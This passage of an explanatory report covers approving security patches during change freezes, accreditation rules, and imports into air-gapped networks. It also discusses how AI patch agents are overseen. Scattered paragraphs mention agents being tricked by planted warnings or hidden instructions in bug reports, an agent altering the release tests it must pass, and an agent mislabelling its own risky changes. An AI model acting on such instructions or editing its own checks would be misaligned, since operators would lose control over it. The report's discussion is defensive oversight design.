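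The order of the work also matters. Inside Privacy summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when the flaw enters the catalogue. Staff have two hours to determine whether they are affected. Within 24 hours, they should save evidence, including the contents of memory, and then patch. They should examine the evidence on the second day and report on the third. A deployer that patched and restarted the servers at 10:05 would have acted quickly, but the restart would have erased whatever an intruder had left in memory.

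By noon on Tuesday, the utility's duty manager might therefore have approved an exception and the administrators might have taken the servers offline. They would spend the afternoon copying memory and logs. In the evening they would patch two servers and test the payment page and the outage map, and on Wednesday morning they would patch the other 38 and reconnect them. Somebody would then have to work on Christmas Eve to look for signs of a break-in. If they found any, the servers might have to go offline again, because patching a server doesn't remove an intruder who is already on it.

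The exception should cover this flaw, these 40 servers and any corrected version of the patch, and should expire when the freeze ends. If it didn't cover corrected versions, administrators would need another approval every few days in a case like Log4j.

### Who may declare the emergency?

The security officer understands the flaw but may not know that tonight's billing run ends at six, while the billing manager knows the schedule but can't judge the flaw. The utility could let the duty manager lift the freeze after calling the owner of whatever it protects. If the owner doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the duty manager could decide alone. Treating an unanswered call as a refusal would leave 40 servers open to attack, though that rule is sensible when an agent asks to restart dangerous machinery.

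A machine can recognise some emergencies without judgement. The KEV catalogue is public, CISA supplies three of the four answers needed, and the utility's inventory supplies the fourth, so a simple program can look up the deadline. In November, the head of IT could sign a policy that lets the deployer patch internet-facing servers during the freeze if the flaw has a three-day deadline, the vendor has signed the patch, and the deployer has saved the evidence and can roll the patch back. The head of IT, rather than the machine, would then be declaring the emergency in advance. For ordinary web servers, this is probably better than asking a tired manager to decide at 3 a.m.

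If a patch agent predicts that attackers will soon use a flaw, it should call the duty manager and give its reasons rather than declare an emergency itself. The prediction might be wrong, or an attacker might have planted a false warning for the agent to read, hoping to get a bad patch installed while most of the staff are on holiday.

People also need the power to declare an emergency before CISA does. The Wiley Rein alert notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but that aren't in the catalogue yet. If the utility finds an attack in its own logs on Monday, it has no good reason to wait for CISA to list the flaw on Tuesday.

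For substation controllers, the NERC standards have their own emergency category, the "CIP Exceptional Circumstance". It covers events such as a natural disaster, imminent equipment failure or a cyber incident that requires emergency assistance, if they affect safety or the reliability of the grid. Each utility must set out in its policy how it declares one. During one, the utility may skip the testing that CIP-010 normally requires before a change to a high-impact system, but it must still authorise the change. A KEV listing alone doesn't appear to qualify.

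### Mitigation is a change too

Taking a server offline or blocking a type of web request changes what the system does, although it feels less drastic than installing new software and a freeze policy may not mention it. If administrators block the web address that attackers are using, they may also cut off field crews who report storm damage through it. On a controller that NERC's rules cover, closing a network port alters the baseline, so CIP-010 requires authorisation just as it does for a patch.

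Microsoft already applies some mitigations automatically. Since 2021, its Exchange mail server has included an emergency service that checks hourly for new mitigations and installs them on customers' own servers. It can block certain web requests or switch off a vulnerable component. The service is on by default and administrators can disable it, so an organisation that leaves it on has given Microsoft standing permission to make these changes, perhaps without realising it.

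Microsoft used the service in autumn 2022, when attackers were exploiting two Exchange flaws that had no patch. Researchers quickly found ways around the blocking rule, and Microsoft had to revise it more than once. The patches came out on 8 November, almost six weeks after the flaws became public. The imperfect rule was better for customers than nothing, but anyone who had marked the servers as safe on the first day was wrong.

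Mitigations need testing, ideally by trying the attack against a server that has the mitigation in place. They are usually easier to reverse than patches, so they are good candidates for standing authorisation. Before the freeze, the utility can identify which web addresses the control room depends on and decide which ones administrators may block without asking.

Somebody also has to remove the mitigation or replace it with the patch. People easily forget a temporary firewall rule once the urgency has passed, and two years later nobody knows why it is there or whether it still works. CIP-007's plans are a good model for the utility's web servers too, because each plan has a date and a senior manager has to sign off on any delay.

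### Why substations should reduce exposure first

For the isolated substation controllers, by contrast, waiting costs less than patching during the freeze. With the earlier figures, a nine-day wait adds about $1,800 in expected breach losses, while patching during the freeze adds about $100,000 if a bad patch would do twice the usual $5 million in damage. Even waiting 90 days for a planned outage in March would add only $18,000. These figures depend on the controllers being hard for attackers to reach, so many OT engineers would put more effort into keeping them that way than into patching them quickly.

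Engineers can usually close a connection at the edge of the substation's network without restarting a controller. Doing so protects the controllers behind it from remote attacks through that connection, including attacks that use undiscovered flaws or no flaw at all. Many industrial protocols don't check who is sending a command, so anyone who can reach a fully patched controller may still be able to open a breaker. The Industroyer malware, which cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016, opened breakers by sending commands in the grid's normal control protocols.

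CISA reasons similarly about the inside of office networks. In Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, the agency explains that intruders there mostly use valid credentials and weak settings, so it recommends segmenting the network and hardening settings instead of requiring patches as urgently.

Reducing a substation's exposure can interfere with operations, because the control room needs its readings. CERT-In recommends data diodes for some OT networks. A data diode lets information travel in only one direction, so a substation could report its voltages while nobody outside could send it anything. That would also block commands from the control room, so data diodes are unsuitable where operators need to switch breakers remotely.

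A controller that is off the internet may be easy to reach from an office computer or a contractor's laptop. If all 600 controllers share one network, malware on that laptop could spread to any that have the flaw. Engineers should close unnecessary connections in October, when they have time to check that the control room can still see and switch every breaker. The utility still has to install the patch at the next outage, and it may need an emergency outage if an attack is already spreading.

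## Does a patch reopen a system's accreditation?

Many government systems, including classified ones, must be accredited, meaning that an official formally accepts the system's security risk before it may operate. In the United States, the official issues an authorisation to operate (ATO). Every patch changes the system that the official accepted. Cancelling the ATO after every change would make it impossible to patch an accredited system within a three-day deadline, but never cancelling it would let an organisation replace the whole system piece by piece under the original ATO.

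### What the official signs

US federal agencies accredit their systems through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which NIST designed. Staff categorise the system by the sensitivity of its information, select and implement security controls, and have them assessed. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), an analysis of the RMF, explains that contractors may carry out the assessment but only a government official can accept the risk.

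The official accepts the risk of one combination of people, processes and technology, used for one mission. The same software generally needs a separate ATO if a different unit uses it for another purpose. The signature therefore means that a named person knew about the remaining weaknesses and considered them tolerable in this setting, not that the product is certified as secure.

Suppose a federal emergency agency wants to use the utility's outage map. The agency's official would receive a description of the service, including its software versions, its outside connections, who can sign in, and how staff test and install patches. Tuesday's patch makes the list of versions out of date. If a patch agent takes over installation, the description of how staff install patches is wrong too.

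Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, compared an authorization to operate (ATO) to "a snapshot in time" of software that changes with every patch. NIST expects officials to review a significant change, which it defines as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Read literally, that definition covers most security patches, because they are meant to affect security.

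Carroll describes a hypothetical manager whose newly authorised system needs updates. The manager can install them and ask forgiveness later, or hold them for months until the official's staff have time to review them. An official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and has been held accountable for breaches but not for delays. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical fixes were waiting for an ATO. That is one person's account, and Carroll found no baseline data on how long authorisation takes, so its contribution to a typical exposure window is unknown.

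### Approving the pipeline instead of each release

Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, made continuous authorisation well known in 2018. Its authorisation covered the pipeline that builds, tests and releases its software, so developers could release tested updates without seeking a new authorisation for each one.

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo to senior leaders, set terms for using this approach across the department. A system has to meet three conditions:

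- Staff monitor all its security controls, with automated monitoring as close to real time as feasible.
- Its defenders can deploy countermeasures during an attack. Scanning and patching alone don't qualify.
- Developers build the software on an approved platform and protect its supply chain.

A continuous authorisation is in effect a standing authorisation for whatever comes through the pipeline. It has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system meets the required standard. The ordinary ATO underneath it stays in force, but its renewal requirements change.

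The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* describes how assessors examine the platform, the processes and the people. An applicant must already have an ATO with no findings rated "high" or "very high". An outside team must try to break in within 90 days and then every year. The applicant must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, so that staff can see which releases a newly discovered flaw affects. The department's chief information security officer, rather than the official who signed the ATO, makes the final decision.

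The authorisation covers the platform and the software that the team builds on it and keeps in an approved repository. It would not cover a fix that an administrator copies onto a server by hand. The pipeline's authorisation may also not cover the machines that will run the software. One team builds software for Navy ships that each have their own ATO, so it needs agreements with the people responsible for those ships before it can transfer software to them. As with the grid engineer and the controller patch, those people know things about the ship that the developers don't.

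The department can withdraw a continuous authorisation if monitoring or an outside assessment finds weak security, or if poor practice leads to an incident. It can also do so if its tolerance for risk changes, so a team could lose the authorisation without having done anything wrong. If an automated alert shows that a problem exceeds an agreed threshold, the system's security provider or assessor may start a review, and the chief information security officer decides whether to revoke the authorisation.

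After revocation, the system can keep running under its original ATO if the official who issued that ATO agrees. But significant changes may then need individual review again, perhaps while the team has to release several fixes quickly because of the incident that led to the revocation.

The main objection to authorising a pipeline is that an attacker who breaks into it, as in the SolarWinds attack, can release software under its authorisation. The department's criteria therefore require teams to monitor the pipeline as well as the finished software, but teams may not do this well. Carroll calls continuous monitoring one of the least consistently executed parts of the RMF, more than a decade after it became a formal requirement.

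Civilian agencies can use a similar arrangement, which NIST calls ongoing authorisation. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025), written by a working group of government and industry specialists, also requires an initial ATO first. Under the NIST guidance quoted in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a software contractor's handbook, the official decides how often to review the risk instead of setting an end date. At each review, the official formally acknowledges the risk if it is still acceptable. An official who never looks at individual patches therefore still has to accept their combined effect at each review.

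### What replaces the Risk Management Framework?

In September 2025, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as the successor to its version of the RMF. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into service, and one of the ten principles is a "constant ATO posture". The construct keeps the ATO but is meant to base it on current rather than old information.

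Arrington said in 2025 that she was "blowing up" both the RMF and ATOs, but in 2026 her successor, Kirsten Davies, described the overhaul as still in progress, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. In August 2026 Carroll judged it too early to assess the results and expected the new construct to suit cloud software best. Equipment that runs in the field may benefit less.

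Congress has tried to change the officials' incentives. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to set time limits for ATO decisions, provide a way to escalate stalled ones and justify delays in writing. Carroll considers this the only reform so far that attaches consequences to being slow. The act doesn't cover officials in the intelligence agencies, so a military system that handles certain intelligence data may still have to wait for a second ATO from an official who has no such time limit.

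### Cloud providers no longer have to ask first

FedRAMP certification lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service, though each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own use. Providers used to need the government's permission for significant changes. FedRAMP announced in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that they could now notify their customers instead. It called the old requirement one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions of cloud services, since a provider with a single version had to ask the government before improving it for any customer.

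FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules, which divide changes into types. The outage-map examples below reflect one reading of how those rules would apply.

| Type of change | When the provider must notify customers | Example for the outage map |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Never | The monthly operating-system update |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing | A database upgrade that breaks some existing functions |
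| Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then after finishing and after verifying | Moving the whole service to a different kind of server platform |
| Change of certification class | A notice isn't enough; the service needs a new assessment | Seeking certification for more sensitive data |

Ordinary patching is therefore exempt. FedRAMP acknowledges that routine changes are often entirely automated and may happen without human intervention, even though they affect security. To count as routine, a patch must be a minor, incremental update with no breaking changes and no major effect on availability.

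The urgency of a flaw doesn't affect how its fix is classified. In FedRAMP's example, a provider replaces all its physical firewalls to remove a vulnerability. That change isn't routine, however dangerous the vulnerability is. In an emergency, a provider may make any significant change without advance notice, but it must supply the usual notices and complete the appropriate assessment afterwards.

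Under these rules, the government no longer approves each change, but the provider still does. Each notice must include the approver's name and title and an analysis of the change's effect on the business or on security. Providers must also record how they classify their changes and show FedRAMP those records on request.

An agency may not learn of an adaptive change until two weeks after the provider has finished it. If the agency considers the new risk unacceptable, it can reconsider its own authorisation, but its data may already have been on the changed service for those two weeks. The arrangement works only if providers classify changes honestly, and they have a reason to label a change "adaptive" rather than "transformative" because they then avoid having to give six weeks' notice. FedRAMP can require a provider to seek prior approval again as a condition of a corrective action plan.

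Providers could adopt the notification rules voluntarily from July 2026. The rules become mandatory for existing services on 1 January 2027. Services certified under FedRAMP's older route have until 1 June to comply, and those under its newer route, 20x, have until their first independent assessment that begins after 1 January.

### The end of monthly scanning

FedRAMP's vulnerability rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP had planned to require them from June 2027 but moved the date forward to match CISA's directive, BOD 26-04. Under the older process, most providers scanned their services for flaws once a month, so a flaw that appeared the day after a scan could go unnoticed for about 30 days. That is ten times as long as the directive allows for fixing the most dangerous flaws.

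Providers that aren't ready may keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules. On 10 November it published a notice on how it would collect information about providers' progress.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to look for flaws persistently and respond promptly. The recommended intervals depend on the certification class and are shortest for class D. The last column covers flaws in the highest impact category that attackers can probably exploit over the internet.

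| Class | Check a sample of similar machines at least every | Reduce the most serious flaws within |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 days | 4 days |
| B | 7 days | 4 days |
| C | 3 days | 2 days |
| D | 1 day | 12 hours |

"Continuous" therefore means anything from daily to fortnightly for these samples, and some checks remain monthly or less frequent. Providers can meet the times in the last column by applying a mitigation that lowers the potential harm instead of installing a patch, and those times are counted from when they have evaluated the flaw. For flaws in the KEV catalogue, FedRAMP expects providers to meet CISA's dates for removing the flaw even if a mitigation already blocks it. Providers "should" meet most of these times, which gives them some room for exceptions, but they "must" detect and manage vulnerabilities.

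FedRAMP also defines vulnerabilities broadly. An outdated description of a security control counts as a vulnerability, and the provider has to fix it like any other. A failure in the detection process counts too. Suppose an update to the outage map fixes a vulnerability but also changes how the service records sign-ins, and nobody corrects the security documents. The utility would then have a new vulnerability, even if the software itself were safe.

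This rule addresses the outdated snapshot. The agency's official doesn't have to approve every patch, but the provider has to keep the description accurate so the official can tell what the signature now covers. A deployment tool could update the list of versions automatically, but a changed procedure is harder to detect because someone has to notice that staff no longer work as the document describes.

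### When an authority must assess the patch

Some products are so sensitive that a government authority has to approve each patch. In New Zealand, *Product Patching and Updating* (2025), part of the security manual issued by the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), the country's signals intelligence agency, sets the rules for patching. It requires agencies to apply critical security patches as soon as possible and within two days of release on systems classified Confidential, Secret or Top Secret ("MUST"). On other systems, it recommends that they apply these patches as soon as possible, "preferably" within two days ("SHOULD").

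High-assurance products, such as equipment that encrypts classified communications, are an exception. They need particularly rigorous evaluation because of the threats they face and the information they protect. Agencies "MUST NOT" patch them until the GCSB has assessed and approved the patch. The bureau may also change its guidance on how to use the product.

An evaluation applies to the product as it was on a certain date. A later patch could weaken an encryption device so that a foreign intelligence service could read its traffic, while messages still arrived and every health check passed. A staged rollout would not reveal this failure, because 300 devices would look as healthy as one. Specialists who can examine the design have a much better chance of finding it.

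A known flaw stays open during the GCSB's assessment. On a literal reading, an agency with a critical patch for an encryption device on a Secret network must install it within two days but doesn't have permission to do so. The GCSB's patching rules set no deadline for the assessment. In the meantime, the agency can use the measures the manual recommends for flaws it can't patch, such as disabling the vulnerable function, restricting access with a firewall or watching for attacks.

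Recent editions of Australia's *Information Security Manual* similarly separate the two cases. Agencies have 48 hours to patch online services when the vendor rates a flaw critical or a working exploit exists. They may patch high-assurance equipment only with the Australian Signals Directorate's approval, using the methods and timeframes it prescribes. This avoids New Zealand's conflict between two absolute rules, because the authority that approves the patch also decides how quickly agencies must install it.

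An automated deployer can work under either manual if its inventory marks high-assurance products and it does not patch them without the authority's approval. If the inventory listed one of these devices as an ordinary router, the deployer could install an unapproved patch within the hour and report success.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device, such as a hospital scanner, before the manufacturer makes them. A change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another submission.

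The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, asks for a plan in three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing its performance and delivering the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a program flags possible tumours on scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a third make, provided it still finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If the retrained version finds only 91%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Teaching the program to detect strokes would change its intended use, so it would need a new review however well it performed.

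The plans work best for changes that a manufacturer can foresee. They suit security fixes poorly, because nobody can describe in advance a patch for an undiscovered flaw. The FDA covers those fixes separately in long-standing guidance, under which a manufacturer generally doesn't need a new clearance for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, as long as the change has no other significant effect on the device.

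Unlike FedRAMP's categories, a plan of this kind gives the reviewer a say in the test and the pass mark before the change exists. It takes more work at the start, and it saves no time if it covers too little. It suits a component that changes repeatedly in a predictable way, such as the model inside a patch agent.

### Is a patch agent a significant change?

Neither FedRAMP's change rules nor the Pentagon's criteria for continuous authorisation mention patch agents. FedRAMP's examples are the closest thing to an official answer, but they support different conclusions.

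An operator who wants to avoid a full review can argue that the agent is only a new maintenance tool. FedRAMP treats swapping one scanning tool for another as an adaptive change, even if the security plan has to be adjusted. It treats adding a model to an approved AI service the same way, as long as this doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. The agent may also install the same files that a person would have. Requiring six weeks' notice for every improvement to the agent would also keep an older model in use longer, possibly one that attackers have learned to trick.

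The case for a full review is stronger when the agent can act on its own. A scanner only reports flaws, but an agent with write access can change every server, which alters the service's risk even if the agent never installs a bad patch. FedRAMP lists a change to a service's risk profile as a sign of a transformative change, and gives replacing the service's underlying management system as an example. The official also accepted a description of people and processes. If an agent now chooses the patches instead of an administrator, that description is partly out of date, even though the outage map runs the same code.

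The agent's access and the data it sees are therefore a better guide than whether the operator calls it a tool or an AI system. FedRAMP's categories might apply to the outage map as follows.

| Change | Likely type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent on an approved AI service drafts change requests from scan results | Adaptive | It can't change a server, and no data go anywhere new |
| The agent gets write access to the live servers | Transformative | One new component can alter the whole service |
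| The agent sends logs containing federal customers' data to a new outside AI company | Transformative | FedRAMP gives a very similar example |
| The agent's model changes, with the same access and data | Adaptive, if it passes agreed tests | It resembles adding a model to an approved service |
| The agent installs the vendor's monthly update | Routine recurring | The patch is ordinary, whoever installs it |

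The second row is the most debatable. A provider could argue that its existing deployment tool has the same write access, so the agent adds no new power. That argument is good if the agent can only submit requests that the tool checks against a fixed policy, but poor if the agent can run any command, because the assessors examined a tool that always follows the same rules.

Continuous authorisation raises the same issue inside the pipeline. The Pentagon's criteria already call for software to shut down faulty components automatically, so acting without human approval is not an obstacle in itself. But the department approved a particular platform, with defined processes and trained staff. If an agent began to write patches, the assessors would want to know how the pipeline tests them. If it could also alter the tests a release must pass, it would be changing what the department had approved,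 and a new review would be hard to avoid.

Model updates are the most awkward case because they are frequent and their effects are hard to predict. A new version may write better patches but also be more likely to follow an instruction hidden in a bug report. The utility and the agency's official could follow the FDA's method by agreeing on the tests in advance. They might give each new version 200 past flaws to fix, 50 requests it should refuse and a set of documents with hidden instructions. Only a version that passed could go into service, followed by an adaptive notice. Any new permission for the agent would need its own review.

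The agent shouldn't classify its own changes, just as it shouldn't approve them, because the agency wouldn't be notified if it labelled a risky update "routine". The utility's contract should also fix the model version until the utility agrees to a new one. Otherwise, an outside company could replace the model without warning, leaving an agent that nobody has tested to patch the servers.

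## How does approval work when the network is cut off?

The utility's 80 air-gapped machines can't download anything, so a person has to bring in every patch. Suppose most of the 80 are ordinary Windows PCs where engineers keep the settings for the grid's protective equipment. For each patch, the utility has to decide separately whether the file may enter the network and whether to install it.

Some organisations also call a network "air-gapped" if it can reach one designated outside system through a gateway or firewall, as Ubuntu's *About airgapped environments* does. This connection, which the utility's network lacks, makes patching quicker but gives attackers a possible way in.

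### A monthly import

In January 2027, a routine import might go as follows.

| Date | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 12 | Microsoft releases its monthly updates, and a server outside the gap collects them | Software |
| 12–19 | The files wait while the office laptops install the same updates | Nobody, unless a problem appears |
| Tue 19 | Check signatures, scan for malware and record each file's hash | Software; an administrator looks into any failure |
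| Tue 19 | **Import approval** | The security officer |
| Wed 20 | Carry the files across on a USB drive | A technician |
| Wed 20 | Scan again, compare the hashes and load the internal repository | Software, started by the technician |
| Thu 21 | Try the updates on four machines | An engineer who uses them |
| Mon 25 | **Installation approval** | The network's owner |
| 25–27 | Install on the other 76 | A deployer inside, with an administrator on duty |

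The week of waiting is deliberate and gives Microsoft time to withdraw a bad update before it reaches the isolated PCs. If those PCs run the same version of Windows as the laptops, the utility can also use the laptops as thousands of test machines, since it was going to patch them anyway.

The signature check belongs outside because a connected machine can look up whether the issuer has revoked the signing certificate. An isolated machine may keep accepting a stolen certificate for months. Once the outside check has passed, the inside machine mainly has to compare hashes to confirm that it received the same files. Anyone who swapped the files on the drive could also swap the list of hashes, so the utility should sign the list or send it separately on paper.

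NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) recommends that an organisation use only portable drives it owns and let only authorised people use them, for authorised purposes. It should scan each drive before and after use, reformat it before moving it to a different environment, and log who used it and when. Write protection stops a machine from adding anything to a drive it only needs to read.

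A clean scan is fairly weak evidence that a file is safe. OPSWAT, which sells products for this kind of transfer, says installers and firmware bundles are difficult or impossible for traditional security tools to inspect. The security officer therefore has to rely mostly on where the file came from.

The inside server can also take three to four hours to validate what it has imported, according to Microsoft's *Configure a Disconnected Network to Receive Updates*, written for older versions of Windows Server. The technician has to load the update files before the catalogue that describes them, or the server treats the updates as failed downloads.

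Only the approvals and carrying the drive strictly need a person, and carrying the drive doesn't authorise anything. Some organisations replace the drive with a data diode that lets data flow only into the isolated network. *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025), a brochure from the vendor Everfox, describes a fully automated version. Software outside the network scans each release and signs a description of it. After the release crosses the diode, software inside verifies the description and scans the release again. Both approvals can then be standing authorisations.

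A data diode doesn't check whether a file is safe, so a malicious update crosses it as easily as a good one. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency wants a sequence of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves.

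### Why one approval isn't enough

The security officer has to judge whether the files come from Microsoft, whether anyone has altered them, and whether the isolated network needs them. She doesn't need to know that the engineers are recalculating relay settings on Monday, because the network's owner knows this and decides which machines may change and when.

The security officer approves imports, and the owner separately approves installation. If one approval covered both, either the officer would be deciding when engineers lose the use of their PCs, or the owner, who most wants the patch, would be judging whether the drive is safe. A file that sits in the repository uninstalled does little harm, so the officer might let in 20 updates of which the owner installs 12.

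Either approval can cover a class of files. Logiq, a British vendor, describes transfers in which software automatically releases low-risk files that meet every policy condition, while unusual formats may need independent review. The utility could let in any Microsoft-signed security update that is at least a week old and that Microsoft hasn't withdrawn, but that policy wouldn't authorize anyone to install the update.

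Microsoft's *Set Up a Disconnected Network (Import and Export Updates)* specifies that update servers on disconnected networks are "always autonomously managed", so administrators inside the network still decide whether to install updates.

Information needs its own human review before it leaves the network. Head office will want to know which machines are patched, but a list of unpatched machines is useful to an attacker, and a crash report may contain the protection settings.

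### What isolation changes

Delay usually costs less on an isolated network than on an internet-facing one. At the earlier 0.001% daily chance of compromise for isolated controllers, and assuming a breach of this network would cost $5 million, the 15 days from release to the last installation add about $750 in expected losses. The same delay on the internet-facing servers would add about $72,000, based on the earlier figures for those servers. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, a vendor's summary of official advice, likewise says that the equipment most exposed to the internet should be the most patched.

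The $750 depends on attackers having no easy way in, and Stuxnet showed that they can find one. This malware, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It could spread on USB drives through a Windows flaw that ran its code as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. Some of its components had valid signatures made with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Every import into an isolated network is therefore also an opportunity for an attacker, and importing patches weekly instead of monthly would mean about four times as many imports.

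Isolation also makes a bad patch harder to deal with. Vendors learn about faults partly from crash reports that connected machines send. If an update clashes with the relay software on the isolated PCs, Microsoft won't find out unless the utility reports it.

Recalls also reach isolated networks late. Microsoft can apply a Known Issue Rollback to home computers without the user doing anything. Microsoft's *Use Group Policy to deploy Known Issue Rollback* explains that on an organisation's managed computers, an administrator has to deploy a policy file and restart the machines. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry the file in first. A warning can arrive sooner, because anyone in the office can read the notice and phone the people inside. Somebody should be responsible for checking for notices and making that call throughout a rollout.

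Nobody outside the network can stop the rollout, so someone inside must have the authority to pause it and roll it back. That person must be on duty, have an account with the necessary rights, and be able to act without reaching a manager first.

### Palantir Apollo

Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, built Apollo to update its own products on networks that are cut off. According to Palantir's *Export and Import*, a server outside the network, called a hub, packs new releases into a bundle. Staff transfer the bundle by whatever process the network requires and upload it to a second hub inside, which manages the upgrades.

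Small programs on the managed systems regularly poll the inside hub for tasks, instead of the hub pushing updates to them. Palantir calls these programs agents, but they follow instructions and aren't AI. Palantir's *Plans and Constraints* explains that the hub issues a task only when it satisfies every relevant constraint. For example, the maintenance window must be open, other software must be at compatible versions, and the necessary files must be available. Apollo is a rule-based deployer, and the constraints that operators set are a standing authorisation.

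When deployment is automated, importing an update and installing it can easily become a single step. Palantir (2023) describes how its operations staff transfer an update into a network certified at Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department category for classified data. Palantir's deployment software, Apollo, then installs it without further intervention. Unless a constraint blocks the update, whoever uploads it also starts the installation. An organisation that wants to approve installation separately could block changes with an Apollo "suppression window" and have the network's owner lift it after testing.

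Bundles can also carry configuration changes. Palantir's *Change requests on Environment import* explains that Apollo approves most of these automatically but requires a person to approve changes that affect security, such as new network rules. If a second bundle arrives while a request is waiting, Apollo adds the new changes to the same request, so anyone who has already reviewed it should read it again before approving it.

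Apollo is designed to keep some authority inside the isolated network. According to Palantir's *Guidelines for exporting and importing data in Apollo*, a bundle can't carry permissions or hub settings, so nobody outside can use one to become an administrator inside. However, people inside can't edit an imported configuration by default, according to Palantir's *Exporting Environments*. If the outside hub transfers editing rights to them, neither side can make edits until the next bundle arrives. An organisation should therefore decide before the first import which settings its staff inside may need to change in an emergency.

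When an update fails, Apollo stops further work on that software but still allows a rollback. If a person ordered the stop, Apollo blocks all work, including rollbacks, so an operator who pauses everything may leave a service half-broken. Palantir's *Suppression windows and canceling Plans* adds that cancelling a task already under way can take a long time, or never happen, if the program running it has stopped responding.

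A recall issued outside reaches the inside hub only with the next bundle. An authorised person inside can also issue a recall, which Palantir's *Issue, edit, and revert a recall* describes as taking effect immediately. A recall can move machines back to an older version only if that version's files are available inside. A bundle contains just the minimum needed to reach the newest version, so the inside repository should keep old versions.

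Apollo also refuses by default to install any recalled release. Palantir acknowledges that this can leave a system on a version with worse flaws than the recalled one. On an isolated network the proper fix may be weeks away, so it may be worth turning on the option that lets Apollo install the less vulnerable release.

In an April 2022 press release, Palantir promised that engineers could "peer into" air-gapped networks from the central hub. According to its current documentation, however, that hub can't show the health of a network's systems or the progress of its updates if the network has no connection.

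All the performance figures come from Palantir. The company reported in 2023 that it could patch or change a service in 3.5 minutes on average, but didn't say whether this included the transfer into an isolated network, which could easily take longer than the installation. Palantir (2025) claims that Apollo fixed the Log4j flaw "within hours" in more than 200 environments, some of them on classified networks. That fix went through four versions, and the claim doesn't specify when customers had the last one. Every page of the white paper also carries a notice that any data in it is "notional".

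The Defense Information Systems Agency gave Palantir's cloud service a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 6 in October 2022, and Palantir's *Apollo for Scalable Continuous Deployment* lists accreditation on the US military's secret network and the intelligence agencies' top-secret one. These approvals are evidence that Apollo's controls met the government's security requirements, but they don't confirm how fast Apollo works.

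Apollo would be of little use on the utility's 80 PCs because it mainly manages services running on servers. The utility could still copy its arrangement, in which a hub inside the isolated network makes the final decision under local rules.

### AI models behind the gap

Mitchell (2026) reported on 30 June in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that US government agencies would be able to run AI models on isolated networks. Palantir builds the models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family of open models, and the software that manages them includes Apollo. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* adds that agencies can keep retraining the models on these networks with new data and feedback. An agency could build a patch agent on such a model, though the companies didn't announce a patching product.

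That agent would have good information about the isolated machines but poor information about the outside world. If its vulnerability data were imported on 20 January and researchers disclosed a serious flaw on 22 January, the agent would report that the affected PCs had no known problem until the next import on 17 February.

The utility can reduce this gap by importing data more often than software. A vulnerability list is small and has a fixed format, so a filter can check every field, which is impossible with an installer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists fixed-format messages among the typical uses of controlled links between networks. The filter should pass only identifiers, version numbers and dates, because free text could contain instructions aimed at the agent. With a weekly list, the agent could at least propose a mitigation while the patch is still outside the network.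 A simple program should also check the list's age and stop the agent from marking a flaw as irrelevant when the list is too old.

The model also goes out of date, and a new version has to be brought in the same way as a patch. Cloudera's *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment* describes an administrator downloading the model files on a connected machine and transferring them by hand. A malware scan can't show whether the new model follows hidden instructions, so each version still has to pass the utility's behaviour tests.

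Retraining the agent inside the network bypasses import approval because nothing crosses the gap. The agent could change substantially without the security officer knowing. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* lists models that drift over time as a risk in OT. The owner should treat each retrained version as a new one that needs testing and installation approval.

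A model's maker may be unable to help if something goes wrong. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports on a court case that began after the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told the court in April that it cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them in classified settings and has no "kill switch" for them. According to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), an executive said that both the government and the cloud provider would have to approve updates.

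A vendor that can't reach a model after delivery still influences it by deciding how to train it beforehand. But because the vendor has no kill switch, the customer has to be able to shut the model down without the vendor.

### An emergency import

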